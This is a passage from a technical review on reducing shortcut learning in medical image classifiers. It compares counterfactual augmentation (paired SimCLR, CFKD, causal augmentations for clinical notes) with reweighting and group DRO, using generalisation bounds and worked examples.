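where s is the similarity between two representations and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the partner is much more similar than everything else in the batch.

SimCLR normally makes two versions of an image by cropping it and changing its colours or contrast. Both versions still come from the same scanner, so a network can use the scanner's look to help match them. Roschewitz and colleagues instead paired each real image with a generated version that looked as if another scanner had taken it. The network can then no longer match the two by the scanner's look and has to rely on the anatomy.

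They tested the method on pneumonia in chest X-rays and on breast density in mammograms. One scanner had produced 90% of the mammograms, so the other scanners were the rare groups, defined here by scanner instead of artefact. Training with the new pairs gave better results than standard SimCLR on most scanners, with the largest gains on the rare ones and when few images had labels. The pairs also helped on external collections from scanners that were not in the training data of either the network or the generator. With DINO-v2, a different contrastive method, they closed most of the gap between the common scanner and the rare ones. There were exceptions, such as a small loss on CheXpert in some settings. The paper plots the AUCs without listing them, so the gains are hard to quantify.

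In the most informative comparison, the team used the same generated images in two ways, either adding them to the training set as if they were independent patients or explicitly pairing each with its real X-ray. Adding them helped on some scanners and made no difference on others, while pairing was more consistent, especially on the rare scanners with SimCLR. Without pairing, the network has no information that a real X-ray and its edited copy show the same patient. In plots, the representations still clustered by scanner after the images were added without pairing, but much less after pairing.

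The team then generated counterfactual images that changed the patient's sex instead of the scanner. Standard SimCLR had performed worse for women than for men. Training with the new image pairs improved pneumonia detection in both sexes for most amounts of labelled data.

The generator did not need disease labels, which makes the method attractive for a hospital with a large unlabelled archive. The method is risky when scanner and disease are correlated, because changing the scanner in an image may also remove a faint pneumonia. The contrastive loss then trains the network to ignore pneumonia. Roschewitz and colleagues compared their method with other forms of pretraining and with a supervised network, but not with group DRO.

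### Why augmentation might need fewer images than reweighting

Group weights and edited images can both remove a correlation. Editing images is more complicated, but Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization* that accurate counterfactuals make better use of a limited data set. They studied clinical notes, where the misleading attribute is the writing style of the doctor or nurse, but the mathematics applies equally to a pacemaker in an image.

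Reweighting the running example so that all four groups count equally gives each image in a small group a weight of 5 and each image in a large one a weight of 0.56. A few images then decide much of the result, which makes it less certain. With probability 1 − δ, the error on balanced data is at most

weighted training error + √(2d₂ ln(1/δ)/N) + d_max ln(1/δ)/N

where N is the number of images, d₂ is the average squared weight and d_max is the largest weight. Here d₂ is 2.78, so the 1,000 images are worth about 360 evenly spread ones. With five images in each small group instead of 50, d₂ would be 25 and they would be worth about 40. For an empty group it is infinite. (The paper's formula for d₂ divides the two distributions the other way round, but these are the weights that reweighting uses.)

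With augmentation, every patient appears once with the device and once without it, so no image needs a large weight. The corresponding limit is

augmented training error + √(ln(1/δ)/N) + D + λ

D is the distance between the generated images and true counterfactuals, averaged over the values of the attribute. λ is the extra error that the best classifier for the generated images makes on real images. Both are zero if the edits are perfect, but neither shrinks as the data set grows.

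Suppose again that 20% of device removals also erase the effusion. This affects 90 of the 1,000 images without a device and none of those with one, so D is 0.045. Taking δ as 0.05 and ignoring λ, which favours augmentation, the amounts added to the training error are:

| Images | Reweighting | Perfect edits | Edits with 20% faulty removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.144 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.062 |

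With 1,000 images, the upper limit on error is lower for augmentation than for reweighting, even when the edits are faulty. With 10,000 images, reweighting has a lower limit than augmentation with faulty edits. These limits don't predict the actual error, but they suggest that augmentation helps most when the small groups are very small and the generator is already good. However, a generator trained on the same data also has few examples of those groups to learn from.

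Feder and colleagues further assume that recorded information, including the diagnosis, accounts for why one writer rather than another wrote a patient's note. They also require every combination of that information and the attribute to occur in the data. This matters for absent groups because, without real examples of a combination, nobody can learn what it looks like or check the generated versions.

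The main experiment estimated how a patient's discharge summary would have differed if another writer had written it. Using numerical representations of the notes, it took a similar patient whom that other writer had discharged, measured the change from an earlier note to the discharge summary, and added that change to the first patient's earlier note. A classifier trained this way on one hospital's notes and tested on notes from elsewhere gained more than seven percentage points in precision and eight in recall over ordinary training. It also beat reweighting and group DRO, both of which improved on ordinary training. Asking a language model for extra examples without matching the patients helped less than any of these methods.

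In a simulation with eight attribute values, Feder and colleagues tested the assumption that counterfactuals are accurate by adding errors to them. Performance fell, most of all under strong correlations, but reweighting became the better choice only when the errors were large. The simulated attribute only shifted a set of numbers by a known amount, which is a much simpler change than removing a pacemaker from an X-ray.

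### Augmentation against group DRO, and the two together

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) is the augmentation method with the most direct comparison on medical images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that edits images to probe a trained classifier's decisions, and a person who corrects the classifier where the edits expose a mistake. For example, a classifier may diagnose effusion from a pacemaker. When the generator erases the pacemaker, the classifier changes its answer to "healthy". A radiologist who still sees the fluid labels the edited image "sick", and it joins the training data as an example of a sick patient without a device. Labelling it "healthy", the class the generator was asked to produce, would have strengthened the shortcut.

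This procedure needs no artefact labels, because the person judges only whether the disease is present. Bender and colleagues also designed it for cases with several artefacts at once. Methods such as deep feature reweighting need enough images in each group, and two diagnoses with three yes-or-no artefacts already make 16 groups. Bender and colleagues report strong gains on five data sets, from synthetic images to an industrial application, particularly with little data and strong correlations.

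The 2026 reproducibility study described earlier tested CFKD and group DRO on the same groups of tissue images. Group DRO had the higher worst-group accuracy on both Camelyon17 training sets, and the two methods tied on the ovarian follicles. On this evidence, group DRO protects the worst group better when artefact labels are available, but CFKD can be used without them.

Counterfactual augmentation can also be combined with group DRO, since it changes the training images and group DRO changes the objective. In their 2024 study of dots and devices, Fathi and colleagues added edited images to the training data of ERM and group DRO classifiers, and reported substantial improvements for the underrepresented groups with both. With real devices, those groups were so small that a five-point gain would depend on about seven people.

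Group DRO makes less difference after a successful augmentation, because the groups are already equal in size. It can still help if one of them remains harder to classify. But it gives more weight to any group with a high loss, even when faulty edits are the cause. In the earlier example of such edits, 90 of the 590 images with neither effusion nor device carry the label "sick", so ERM would give a patient with neither a 15% probability of effusion. Group DRO would put more weight on the group with the wrong labels until its loss matched that of the healthy group, raising the predicted probability for such patients to 23%. A developer who combines the methods could calculate the group weights from real images alone, wherever a group has enough of them, and use the edited images only to train the network.
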